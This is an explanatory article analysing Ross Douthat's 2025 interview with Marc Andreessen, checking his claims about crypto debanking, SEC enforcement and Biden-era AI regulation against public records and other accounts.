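# Ross Douthat's 2025 interview with Marc Andreessen on the tech right and AI regulation

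## The interview, the two speakers and the moment

"How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms" is a podcast interview in which Ross Douthat, then a conservative opinion columnist at The New York Times, questioned the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen about the politics of the American technology industry. The Times published it on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. Andreessen had backed the Democratic candidate in most presidential elections since the 1990s, but in 2024 he endorsed Trump and gave money to groups supporting him. He told Douthat that the Biden administration had driven him into politics, first by its treatment of cryptocurrency companies and then by what he took to be its plans for artificial intelligence.

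The New York Times' *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (2025) first went out on "Matter of Opinion", a Friday discussion show that Douthat hosted with colleagues from the paper's opinion section. The Times then gave Douthat his own programme, "Interesting Times with Ross Douthat", and republished the conversation in its feed on 6 April 2025, four days before the official launch. In the launch announcement, *A New Podcast From Opinion*, Strasser (2025) grouped Andreessen with Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the activist Christopher Rufo as leading figures on the right whom Douthat had recently interviewed. The paper was offering its listeners a guide to the people around the new president, and the conversation is best read as one participant's explanation of his own motives. This account relies on two published excerpts of the interview, a long one in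 Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* and a shorter one that the blog werd.io reproduced under the interview's own title.

In 2011 nearly all the tech industry's leaders seemed to back the Democrats, according to Harvard's Ash Center. By the start of Trump's second term, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had moved away from the party, and Elon Musk and Andreessen were strong supporters of Trump. Commentators began to use the term "tech right" for the technology founders and investors who moved to the Republican side around 2024. Andreessen was one of the group's most talkative members, and the interview took place just as it was about to gain real influence on policy.

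### The two speakers

Douthat became a Times opinion columnist in April 2009 (Editor & Publisher, *Introducing 'Matter of Opinion,' a new podcast from New York Times Opinion*). He writes about politics and religion from the right, and his 2025 book *Believe* argues that everyone should be religious. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that the CBS programme "60 Minutes" had hired him. In October he also became a weekly columnist at The Free Press, the online publication founded by the journalist Bari Weiss (Katz, 2026, *Ross Douthat Joins The Free Press as Weekly Columnist*).

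Andreessen was born in 1971 and grew up in rural Wisconsin. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser. He then co-founded Netscape, whose browser was the most popular of the 1990s. AOL bought the company in 1999, for $4.2 billion according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He became an early investor in Facebook and joined its board. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz, a longtime business partner, founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually shortened to a16z.

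Before 2024 he mostly supported Democrats. The Free Press lists his support for Bill Clinton in 1996, Al Gore in 2000, John Kerry in 2004, Barack Obama in 2008 and Hillary Clinton in 2016. But he gave $100,000 to the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012, and he preferred the Republican Carly Fiorina in the 2016 primaries until she dropped out. In 2024 he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named him in March 2026 to the council that advises the president on science and technology, alongside Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia.

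### What a venture capitalist has at stake

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys shares in young companies that usually make no profit yet. Most of these investments return little, but a few of the companies grow enormously. The firm earns its money by selling its shares in those companies, either on the stock market or to a larger company that buys the whole start-up. It keeps part of the gain, commonly about a fifth, and passes the rest to its investors. Because a few successes must make up for all the failures, anything that limits how large a new company can grow, or keeps it out of a market, matters greatly to the firm.

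Rules on AI can do both, and the effect depends partly on how a model reaches its users. An AI model consists largely of numbers, often many billions, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model without asking permission. These are open-weight models, which Andreessen and many others call "open-source A.I.", although developers often release the weights without the training data. The developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation. Start-ups can therefore depend on an open-weight model, which also costs nothing to license, but nobody, including officials worried about misuse, can withdraw a dangerous capability after release.

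Suppose a government required a licence and expensive safety tests before anyone could release a powerful model. A company with tens of thousands of employees could absorb the cost, but a start-up with twenty might not be able to, and investors would consider that before funding it. If the law also made developers liable for what others did with their published weights, fewer developers would publish them. Start-ups that had built their products on free models would then have to rent models from the few companies able to train their own.

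In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) generalise this worry. "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups, as opposed to the largest technology companies. They argue that successful companies, once established, seek laws that protect their position and that newcomers cannot afford to comply with. This is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Andreessen and Horowitz also object to regulators who stop big companies from buying start-ups, and to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which are rises in an asset's value before its owner sells it. Both objections are as much about investors' returns as about the freedom to invent.

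Andreessen has a direct stake in these questions. By the time of the interview, his firm, a16z, had invested in Mistral AI in France and Black Forest Labs in Germany, both of which publish open-weight models. It had also raised crypto funds of $2.2 billion in 2021 and $4.5 billion in 2022. According to Fintool's *Marc Andreessen*, he sits on the board of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and a16z is a significant shareholder. He is also a director of Meta, Facebook's parent company, which listed him on its board eleven days before the Times published the interview (Meta, 2025).

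Andreessen's seat on Meta's board complicates his role as a spokesman for small companies. Meta is one of the world's largest technology firms, so a policy that favoured a few giants might have favoured it. But Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, so a ban on open release would have hurt it too. Horowitz was open about the commercial motive. When the two men endorsed Trump, he listed "the future of our business" ahead of new technology and America among the things at stake, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024).

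None of this refutes Andreessen's arguments about AI policy, which readers can judge on their merits. But readers have to rely on his memory and fairness when he reports private conversations, and his financial interest is a good reason to look for other witnesses.

### What he had said before

Andreessen had a long public record on AI before the interview. On 6 June 2023 he published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words in which he told people to stop "freaking out" about the technology (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). Later that month he said he had written it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). In a recorded conversation that his firm posted on 16 June, he argued that the free market should decide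 the future of AI (Andreessen and Casado, 2023, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*).

His next statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, was broader and angrier. He presented technological growth as the main source of human welfare and wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names used by a decades-long campaign against technology. He did not side with a party, however, calling techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and saying that its adherents included people of the left and the right. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, two weeks after the manifesto appeared.

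The meetings with White House staff that Andreessen described to Douthat took place in May 2024. On 5 July he and Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", which warned that regulators were about to do to AI what they had done to blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. That essay, too, was formally neutral. The two men promised to support or oppose politicians of any party based on how they treated start-ups.

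Eleven days later, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) endorsed Trump in *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their own podcast in which they compared the two men's policies on crypto, AI and the taxation of start-ups. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported that they were among many leading Silicon Valley figures then declaring their support for him.

About four weeks after the November election, Andreessen gave Bari Weiss a two-hour interview for The Free Press. The publication disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in it. He told Weiss that the Biden administration had felt "seething contempt" for technology. He also introduced "The Deal", his name for an unspoken bargain that he says once tied technology founders to the Democrats. Much of what he told Douthat about six weeks later was part of the same account.

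The May 2024 meetings cannot have caused Andreessen's opposition to AI regulation, because he had already been arguing against it in public for eleven months. He himself says that he and Horowitz went to Washington to pass on concerns they already had. The meetings could explain why he went from opposing a policy to opposing a president, since the partisan endorsement came after them and the earlier writings had avoided one.

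### What he told Douthat

Andreessen attributed the industry's move to changes in its employees and then to pressure from the government. He said that the typical recruit from an elite university such as Harvard wanted to know about pay and promotion in 2006, but by 2013 thought that capitalism and technology were evil. He described officials who threatened executives, regulators who enforced rules they would not define, and a "terror campaign" against crypto that included debanking, in which banks closed or refused accounts, allegedly under pressure from regulators. He and Horowitz had hoped that the attack on crypto would pass. When they came to believe that AI was next, he said, "we realized we had to get involved in politics."

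Douthat challenged Andreessen's claim that the Biden administration had wanted to "kill" AI. He said Biden's officials would say they wanted America to lead the world in AI while keeping dangerous technology from its enemies. Andreessen laughed and replied that such a policy would have been great compared with the real one. He said that in meetings in May 2024, senior White House staff told him and Horowitz that AI would belong to two or three large companies under direct government control and that there would be no AI start-ups.

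In the same exchange, Andreessen said officials wanted to supervise AI to suppress hate speech and misinformation, and he objected that this amounted to complete political control of the technology. He also thought open-source AI could not be banned in practice because it was "just math and code on the internet". He said the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to mathematics or AI if it had to.

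## Why Andreessen says Silicon Valley left the Democrats

Andreessen's account of the break starts about thirty years before his meetings in Washington, when technology founders and the Democratic Party had an understanding. He says radical employees undermined it and Biden's regulators ended it. Public records offer some evidence on every part of this account, with a great deal on banks and crypto but very little on what young engineers believed.

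### The Deal

Andreessen described the Deal at length to Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Hoover dates the recording to 9 January 2024, but the year must be 2025, because the two men discuss the "president-elect" and Elon Musk's plans for cutting the federal government. They therefore spoke about a week before the Times published Douthat's interview.

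Under the Deal, an entrepreneur built a company, created jobs, sold shares to the public and became rich. He then gave the money to charity, and his obituary called him an entrepreneur and a philanthropist. The press admired such people, and the White House invited them in. According to Andreessen, almost everyone under fifty in Silicon Valley was a Democrat, and everyone he knew accepted these terms.

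The Deal was unspoken, so there is no text to check Andreessen's description against. The most revealing part of that description is the government's role. Robinson suggested that under the Deal "the government leaves you alone", and Andreessen agreed, but he then described something more generous. If a foreign port seized a company's goods, the State Department would step in. Al Gore had sponsored the laws that funded the internet's early backbone and the national supercomputer centres, including the one in Illinois where Andreessen did his first important work. By his own account, the government had actively supported founders, so when it later began to police them, they lost that support as well as their freedom.

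Some listeners thought Andreessen was expressing only hurt pride. The political writer Thor Benson, in a reaction collected by Raw Story, said of Andreessen and his peers that "they don't like that everyone doesn't worship them anymore." Andreessen cheerfully called the flattery "amazing". But people who enjoyed being admired can still have a fair complaint about how officials treated them afterwards.

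A bigger difficulty is that Andreessen had already backed a Republican in 2012, when by his account the Deal still worked. He says it began to unravel in 2013. NBC Bay Area's *Marc Andreessen Switches to the Right* reports that he told CNBC in 2012, "I turned 40 last year," to explain why it was time to switch to Mitt Romney. He thought Romney understood business better than Barack Obama did. In 2008 he had given Obama the maximum contribution, according to the Benton Institute's *Tech world cools to President Obama*. The donation database LittleSis now lists $200,000 from him to the pro-Romney super PAC, twice the sum reported at the time.

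The Free Press left this episode out when it introduced him in December 2024, writing that his political history "was always with the Democrats". Andreessen himself volunteered it when Robinson read out a list of the Democrats he had supported, adding "a brief detour to Mitt Romney". In 2016 he returned to the Democrats to back Hillary Clinton, reasoning that "traditional awful is better than radical awful" and assuming she would share her husband's enthusiasm for technology. This looks like the record of a donor who usually preferred Democrats and left them when he thought a Republican would be better for business. If so, his choice in 2024 had a precedent, and a theory about the culture of young employees is less necessary to explain it.

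### The young employees

Andreessen's theory is that war and financial crisis radicalised a generation of students between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. He says these students took jobs at technology companies from about 2012 and won over older colleagues, who wanted to seem "cool and with it". The change brought demands at social media firms to define and remove hate speech and misinformation, which he says led to political censorship. Andreessen was on Facebook's board and had invested in Twitter and LinkedIn, so he can speak as a witness to some of those discussions.

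Andreessen summed this up for Douthat by describing the "median" Harvard graduate as a careerist in 2006 and a revolutionary by 2013, but he offered no statistics to support this. Ben Werdmuller, who writes the blog werd.io, called the picture "a little bit overblown" in his commentary on *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*. He pointed out that the industry was still booming and full of engineers and designers doing their jobs. He also denied that the critics were all young, saying that workers of every age were coming to terms with what their industry was doing to politics, society and the environment. Andreessen agrees that older employees joined in, but he attributes this to fashion, while Werdmuller attributes it to conscience.

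Donations give a rough idea of where staff stood just before the supposed turn. In the 2012 campaign, people at 15 technology companies had given Obama $1.44 million and Romney $340,000, according to figures in IVN, an online political news site. *Mitt Romney, Silicon Valley's New Darling?* (Martens, 2012) attributed the Romney money to the companies' employees. But in a poll that Black Enterprise's *Mitt Romney's Top Tech-Savvy Moves* reported the same year, 64% of the technology executives, investors, entrepreneurs and consultants surveyed thought their industry would do better under Romney.

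So tech executives and their employees were probably already divided politically before 2013. But the employees who donated favored Obama, whom Andreessen remembers as a supporter of the industry, and donating to Obama doesn't suggest a wish to tear down capitalism. Donors are also a small and unusually political part of any workforce. These donation figures can't show whether employees moved further left afterward.

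Conservatives who sympathise with Andreessen point to events instead. *A New Fusionism*, an essay in the religious conservative magazine First Things, recalls that Google fired the engineer James Damore in 2017 after he questioned corporate diversity policy. The firing is good evidence that dissent on the subject was risky at one large company, but weaker evidence of what the typical recruit believed. Even a thoroughly radical workforce would not by itself explain why its employers turned against a president, so Andreessen's account also depends on what the government did.

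### Pressure on Meta and on the banks

Andreessen's first example is Meta. He told Douthat that senior officials had phoned the company, screamed at executives and threatened to destroy them if they did not obey. His source was Mark Zuckerberg's recent appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast. The lines he attributed to the officials, such as "We own you", are his paraphrase of Zuckerberg's account, so they convey the tone as Andreessen understood it but are not reliable as quotations. As a Meta director, he might have been able to offer firmer evidence, but here he relied on the podcast.

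The charge of debanking is more serious and much better supported. Andreessen said the Biden administration had "debanked an entire generation of founders" and their families. On Rogan's programme in November 2024, he had put the number at roughly 30 founders. Axios' *Debanking and tech founders* (2024) pointed out that he had offered no evidence and that it was unclear what had happened to whom, or when. But *Debanking hurts everyone* (Carter and Campbell, 2024) names four prominent figures in the crypto industry, including David Marcus and Tyler Winklevoss, who responded to the claim with stories of their own.

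A year later, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) concluded that pressure from regulators had led to the debanking of "at least 30 entities and individuals". Their footnote for the figure cites Andreessen's appearance on Rogan, so the report repeats his count without independently confirming it.

People use "debanking" to mean two different things. A bank may close a crypto company's ordinary account, leaving the company unable to pay its staff, or it may decide not to offer crypto services to its own customers. The second does no direct harm to a founder's current account, but it does limit the industry's access to the financial system.

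Regulators discouraged banks from offering crypto services. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, sent 25 "pause" letters to 24 institutions. In an October 2022 letter, which the FDIC (2025) released with names redacted, a regional director wrote to a bank that planned to let its customers buy and hold Bitcoin through a mobile app, asking it to "refrain from providing this service" until the agency had finished its review. She did not ask the bank to close anyone's account. Keely (2025), in *FDIC 'Pause' Letters Focused On Banks' Crypto Activity*, also found that the letters generally stopped short of scrutinising banks' decisions to provide traditional services to crypto customers.

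These papers became public because Coinbase, a crypto exchange in which a16z holds shares, sued for them under freedom of information law. In February 2025, shortly before a court-ordered deadline, the FDIC released 175 more documents. According to the agency's index, 64 concern the banks that had received pause letters and 111 concern other institutions. Travis Hill, the acting chairman under Trump, said that banks' requests had been "almost universally met with resistance". He said supervisors repeatedly asked for more information, left banks waiting for months or told them to stop, and most banks gave up. Hill had criticised the agency's crypto policy before he took charge of it, but he published the documents he was describing at the same time as his statement.

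Other regulators acted similarly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, required them to get its written non-objection before starting certain crypto activities. The Federal Reserve later did the same for state banks it supervised that wanted to deal in digital tokens tied to the dollar. In January 2023 the three agencies jointly told banks that they were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer. The House staff argue that the rest of the statement, with its long list of crypto's risks, gave banks the opposite impression. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller under Trump, endorsed the House report in a statement from the OCC (2025) and said that Biden's regulators had kept banks from engaging with digital assets.

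There is less evidence about closed accounts. The clearest case in the House report is Anchorage Digital, a company that holds crypto assets for institutions. Its chief executive, Nathan McCauley, testified to the Senate that in June 2023 its bank of more than two years gave thirty days' notice that it would close the company's account. Anchorage had used the account to hold client fees and pay wages and other daily expenses. The bank said it was not comfortable with the transactions of Anchorage's crypto clients. This was debanking in the full sense, but McCauley's testimony does not establish whether a regulator had pressured the bank or the bank had judged the risk itself.

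Outsiders can rarely tell whether a bank or the government was behind an account closure. Banks do not have to give a reason, and the law forbids them to disclose that they have reported a customer for suspicious activity. A week after the Times published the interview, the House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote to Andreessen and others to find out whether debanking came from "financial institutions themselves or from government actors".

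Schwartz (2024), in *As accusations of ‘debanking’ grip Silicon Valley*, had no doubt that banks cut off crypto companies in early 2023, soon after the exchange FTX collapsed. But he preferred the simpler explanation that regulators had warned about crypto in public, and banks may have decided for themselves that such customers cost too much to supervise. Nic Carter, the investor who had popularised the theory of a secret campaign, believed that officials gave their instructions orally. He admitted to Schwartz that "all we have is circumstantial evidence", and Coinbase's chief lawyer, Paul Grewal, agreed that proof was still missing.

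Documents released since then have strengthened Andreessen's charge that regulators obstructed lawful crypto business at banks. Regulators did this mostly through letters and delays that were hard to challenge. He also charges that officials set out to strip founders and their families of bank accounts, but the evidence for this is still largely what the founders themselves have said and inference from officials' general hostility.

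### Wells notices

Andreessen also accused the government of "regulation through enforcement", meaning that it sued companies without first telling them the rules. He mainly meant the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments. Under its chair Gary Gensler, the SEC treated most digital assets as securities, and crypto companies said its registration rules did not fit their products. In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule widening the definition of a securities dealer, which critics expected to cover crypto traders, and a federal court struck it down that November. The ruling supports the complaint that the SEC was exceeding its powers, but the SEC's adoption of the rule weakens the claim that it would never write any.

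Andreessen wrongly told Douthat that a Wells notice is "basically a public announcement that the government is going to sue you". The SEC's enforcement manual defines it as a communication in which SEC staff tell a person involved in an investigation that they have provisionally decided to recommend a case, name the alleged violations and invite a reply. A&O Shearman's *SEC Enforcement Manual Updates* confirms that a 2026 revision left this definition unchanged, so it also applied when Andreessen spoke. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the agency keeps its investigations confidential and will not confirm that one exists unless it brings charges. Even after a notice, the commissioners must authorise any lawsuit.

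His broader point is still partly right after this correction. A company can publish its own notice, and one with outside shareholders may feel bound to do so. Investors who hear of it may leave before any court has considered the case. A provisional recommendation could badly hurt a small firm, though "death sentence" is too strong a term for it.

### Access or policy

In 2024 Andreessen gave more than $5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to ProPublica, and $33.5 million to a political group that promotes cryptocurrency. The larger crypto donation suggests that crypto policy mattered to him at least as much as the presidency. His large donations on AI came later. By January 2026 he and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51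 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

Mike Masnick thinks the real issue was access, not policy. His Techdirt article *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* revisits the July 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, and finds them preoccupied with who would meet with them. Horowitz complained that they had been unable to meet Biden. They had asked Gensler for a meeting at least half a dozen times, and even a former office mate of his at MIT could not arrange one. Trump had just hosted them for a three-hour dinner at his golf club. Masnick adds that they have not publicly regretted their choice, although he thinks Trump's later AI policy went further than anything Biden had proposed.

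He finds support in Tim Miller's interview with the investor Jason Calacanis for The Bulwark, a political website. Miller asked why Silicon Valley's investors had been so angry with Biden, who had not raised their taxes, yet put up with Trump's tariffs. "Because Biden didn't return their calls," Calacanis replied. He said that business people like a "coin-operating" arrangement, in which they pay for a hearing and get one. Calacanis moves in the same circles as Andreessen but does not speak for him, and he said he was explaining an attitude he did not necessarily share.

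ProPublica's reporting suggests a financial motive. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that polices lenders and payment companies, had investigated eight firms in which a16z invested. One of them, the online lender LendUp, had to stop making loans in 2021, and the bureau later set aside $40 million for its customers. Andreessen told Rogan that the bureau existed to "terrorize finance". Pirate Wires' *Marc Andreessen and the CFPB*, which defends Andreessen, quotes the journalist Lee Fang, who objected that the bureau had loudly opposed debanking and had investigated a16z's start-ups for cheating people. After Trump took office, the bureau's inquiries into three a16z-backed companies stopped.

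Andreessen has a good answer to the charge that he only wanted access. If a regulator won't write clear rules, a company can learn what the law requires only by asking, and a regulator who refuses to meet the largest investor in the field while suing its companies has made a policy choice. Calacanis made much the same point to Miller, saying that a business in the room can explain that "this regulation doesn't make sense". But a dinner with the president is a poor substitute for clear rules, because it helps only the people he invites. Companies could also reach regulators through routine channels. When the consumer bureau proposed in 2023 to supervise digital payment firms, a16z objected in a comment letter, and the final rule left crypto out.

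A lack of access doesn't explain the quarrel over AI either. In the same podcast, Horowitz said they had met Biden's chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Gensler had shut them out over crypto, but they made their case on AI to senior officials and were angrier afterward than before.

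## What Andreessen says the White House told him about AI

Andreessen told Douthat that he and Horowitz were angered in May 2024 by White House officials' plan to leave AI to two or three large companies under government control. By his account, the plan allowed no start-ups and included classifying mathematics if necessary. The officials supposedly said that the days when people could write AI code and release it on the internet "are over", and that they meant to carry out the plan under Biden and continue it in a second term.

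Biden's published policies mostly fit Douthat's kinder description, American leadership with safeguards. Andreessen answered, in a reply Mind Matters quotes at length, that officials said something very different in private. The best way to test that claim is to compare the accounts he and Horowitz have given of the conversation.

### A forecast, a preference or a ban

An official who says that AI will come down to two or three companies could be predicting that training the best models will become too expensive for anyone else. The official could also be expressing a preference, because a few large firms are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones, or saying that the government will ban new companies from entering. Only a ban would justify Andreessen's claim that the administration wanted to "kill" AI start-ups, although a strong preference would worry an investor too.

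The two men first described the officials' views in July 2024, on the podcast in which they endorsed Trump. Andreessen told the story to Joe Rogan that November (transcribed by Inside Analysis) and to Bari Weiss in December. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, later quoted what he told Weiss. In January 2025, the month of the Douthat interview, Andreessen also touched on the subject on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Marc Andreessen*).

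| When and to whom | What officials reportedly said or intended | Closest meaning | Quoted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, their own podcast | Start-ups won't be important, and only a few companies can field big models | Forecast | Techdirt |
| November 2024, Rogan | Start-ups can't succeed, and the government won't permit them to | Forecast and ban | Inside Analysis |
| December 2024, Weiss | The government will protect two or three big companies from competition and control them | Preference and ban | MRC Free Speech America |
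| January 2025, Douthat | "There will be no start-ups" | Ban | Mind Matters |
| January 2025, Fridman | A "declared intent" to put AI under the same controls as social media and banks | Political control | Lex Fridman Podcast |

The claim about start-ups became stronger over time. In the July passage, the speaker, apparently Horowitz, said the White House thought it knew how the market would develop. He complained that officials had "never heard of distillation", a technique for training a small model on a larger one's outputs, which helps smaller companies catch up. That reply makes sense if officials had predicted that small companies would fall behind, but it would be odd if they had just said the government would forbid them.

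In July, Andreessen sounded unsure about what the officials wanted. Hetzner quotes him warning that Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries. He asked whether the officials didn't understand what they were doing or were "doing this deliberately". He may have meant the question rhetorically, but if officials had told him two months earlier that there would be no start-ups, he would already have known it was deliberate.

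At the time, Andreessen gave a proposed 25% annual tax on unrealised gains, rather than AI, as the decisive reason for his endorsement. He called it "the final straw" and "the thing that tipped me hard on top of everything else". The tax was meant for people worth more than $100 million, but he expected it to hit founders whose wealth existed only on paper. Six months later he told Douthat that the threat to AI had made him and Horowitz realise they had to get involved in politics. Both could have mattered, but AI had clearly become more important in his account.

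The version Andreessen gave Weiss is the most widely quoted. He said officials told him flatly not to fund AI start-ups and said they planned to wrap the big companies in "a government cocoon". He told Weiss he was paraphrasing, but MRC Free Speech America leaves this out and prints the cocoon passage as the officials' own words.

In May 2024, it would have been reasonable to expect only two or three AI companies to survive. Andreessen explained the economics behind this forecast to Fridman, saying that only the giant cloud-computing companies and foreign governments' investment funds could provide a developer of large models with billions of dollars. But he also counted at least six companies with world-class models, whereas two years earlier OpenAI had seemed far ahead. Officials who expected so few survivors were probably underestimating the competition, but many people in the industry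 shared their reasoning.

### The remark about physics

Andreessen's account of the physics remark has changed less. In July 2024 he gave what he called a "verbatim" version, in which officials said that nuclear research had "vanished" into secrecy and that they were "absolutely capable of doing that again". They said they would classify any area of mathematics they thought was leading in a bad direction. In the version he gave Douthat, they said they would do so only if they needed to.

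Horowitz described the same exchange in a February 2026 newsletter interview, *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He said he himself had argued to the official that AI is mathematics at its core, so restricting models means "outlawing math in some way". The official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and said the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still secret.

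Two people who were in the room remember a similar remark, so an official probably said something like it. But they are business partners who have told the story together, so they are not fully independent witnesses. In Horowitz's version, which is less alarming, he raised what he thought was an absurd consequence of regulation, and the official answered that the government had the power to do it. AWG had asked about "plans to classify AI progress", but Horowitz reported only a claim about what the government could do, and an official can claim a power without planning to use it.

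### Who was in the room

On the July podcast, Horowitz said he and Andreessen had met Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo, but he didn't attribute the remarks about start-ups or physics to any of them. In 2026 he referred to the official who made the physics remark as "he", which would rule out Raimondo. That official could have been Zients, Sullivan or an aide whom neither investor has named.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, partly answered Andreessen's story in March 2025, when Ezra Klein asked him about it on another New York Times podcast. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and that they had talked about start-ups and competition. He defended the administration's record on competition and said that the growing scale of AI training favoured big companies, a trend the administration had in many ways pushed against. It is unclear whether that meeting was one of those in May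 2024. But his view of the market is close to the forecast that Horowitz described in July 2024, and he presented it as a problem the government wanted to reduce.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further and rejected the story when Weiss asked him about it on her podcast shortly after Andreessen's appearance. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that he and other companies had met with the administration, but that nobody had proposed letting only a few companies build AI and then telling them what to do.

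Altman had little reason to protect Biden's officials. He called the administration "not that effective" and doubted it was competent enough for such a scheme, although he praised Raimondo. But he attended different meetings, so he can't say what Andreessen heard. He also had a reason to deny the plan existed, because OpenAI would have been an obvious choice for one of the two or three protected companies.

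In the same interview, he said that safety rules should apply only to OpenAI and "a small handful of others" with the most powerful systems, which he meant as a way to spare start-ups. An investor who expected his start-ups to compete with those companies might have taken a similar statement from an official quite differently. This may partly explain why the two men's accounts differ, though nobody who attended the May meetings has confirmed it.

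### Biden's policy on paper

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, did single out the largest developers. It required a company to report to the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company had to describe how it protected the model's weights and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

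A training run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million or more in 2024, so the rule didn't affect most start-ups. It required companies to file reports, not to get a licence, and it set no limit on the number of companies. Andreessen's worry about a cartel makes more sense as a prediction of where the rule would lead. The order told the commerce secretary to keep the technical thresholds up to date, so a later administration could have lowered them, and Congress could have replaced the reporting requirement with a licensing one.

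Other policies were evidence against a plan to shelter a few large companies from competition. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair Biden had appointed, opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft, Amazon and Google's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic harmed competition. A government with such a plan would have had little reason to start this inquiry, although the commission is formally independent of the White House.

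The administration's record on open-weight models is even harder to reconcile with what Andreessen told Douthat. Under the executive order, the Commerce Department studied the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. In its report of 30 July 2024, less than three months after the meetings, the department recommended against restricting the open models then available and said the government should watch for evidence that future ones were more dangerous.

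In January 2025, a few days before the Times published the interview, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI chips and models. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, but published weights were exempt. Biden's last major AI rule treated open models more leniently than closed ones, the opposite of what Andreessen said he had been told to expect. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

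None of this proves that Andreessen misremembered the meetings. Officials may speak more bluntly in private than in published documents, or describe personal views that their colleagues later reject. Andreessen also said the plan extended into a second term, which never came. Pirate Wires, a technology publication that has defended him elsewhere, describes Biden's team as "perpetually of two minds about the AI industry" and doubts that everyone writing its policy gave American leadership the same priority. In a divided administration, one senior official could have favoured strict control while the Commerce Department was defending open models.

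Written records might show what officials told Andreessen. The public cannot request Biden's White House papers under freedom of information law until January 2030, five years after he left office. The public can already request Commerce Department records, so notes of any meeting with Raimondo could be released sooner.

### Could the government classify mathematics?

The official's history was partly right. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of their nuclear fuel and the use of that fuel to generate power. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without government help.

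The government tested this power in 1979, when The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified sources and interviews, but a federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine then ran the article. Officials did try to suppress knowledge that a private person had assembled from open material, but they failed. Because they withdrew, no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

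Secrecy did cover whole areas of applied research. The United States kept its work on controlled fusion, a possible source of electricity, largely secret until 1958, and weapon design remains classified. But physicists had published the discovery of fission in 1939, and the government released a general account of the bomb project in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Universities kept teaching nuclear physics, and journals kept publishing research on it.

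Horowitz told AWG it was "startling" how little progress fundamental physics had made since the time of Einstein and John von Neumann, and asked whether the government had hidden an idea that would have solved its problems. He said he didn't know what was still classified, so this is only speculation. He also overlooks the theory of quarks and the forces between them, which physicists developed in the open literature in the 1960s and 1970s. His claim that secrecy failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union is better supported, since Soviet spies obtained detailed plans.

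Copying this system for AI would have required a new law. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. Under the ordinary classification rules in force in 2024, officials could classify only information that the government owned, produced or controlled, and could not classify basic research without a clear link to national security. They generally could not have classified a company's own mathematics. Congress could have tried to extend the "born secret" principle to AI, but the companies would surely have challenged the law as a violation of free speech.

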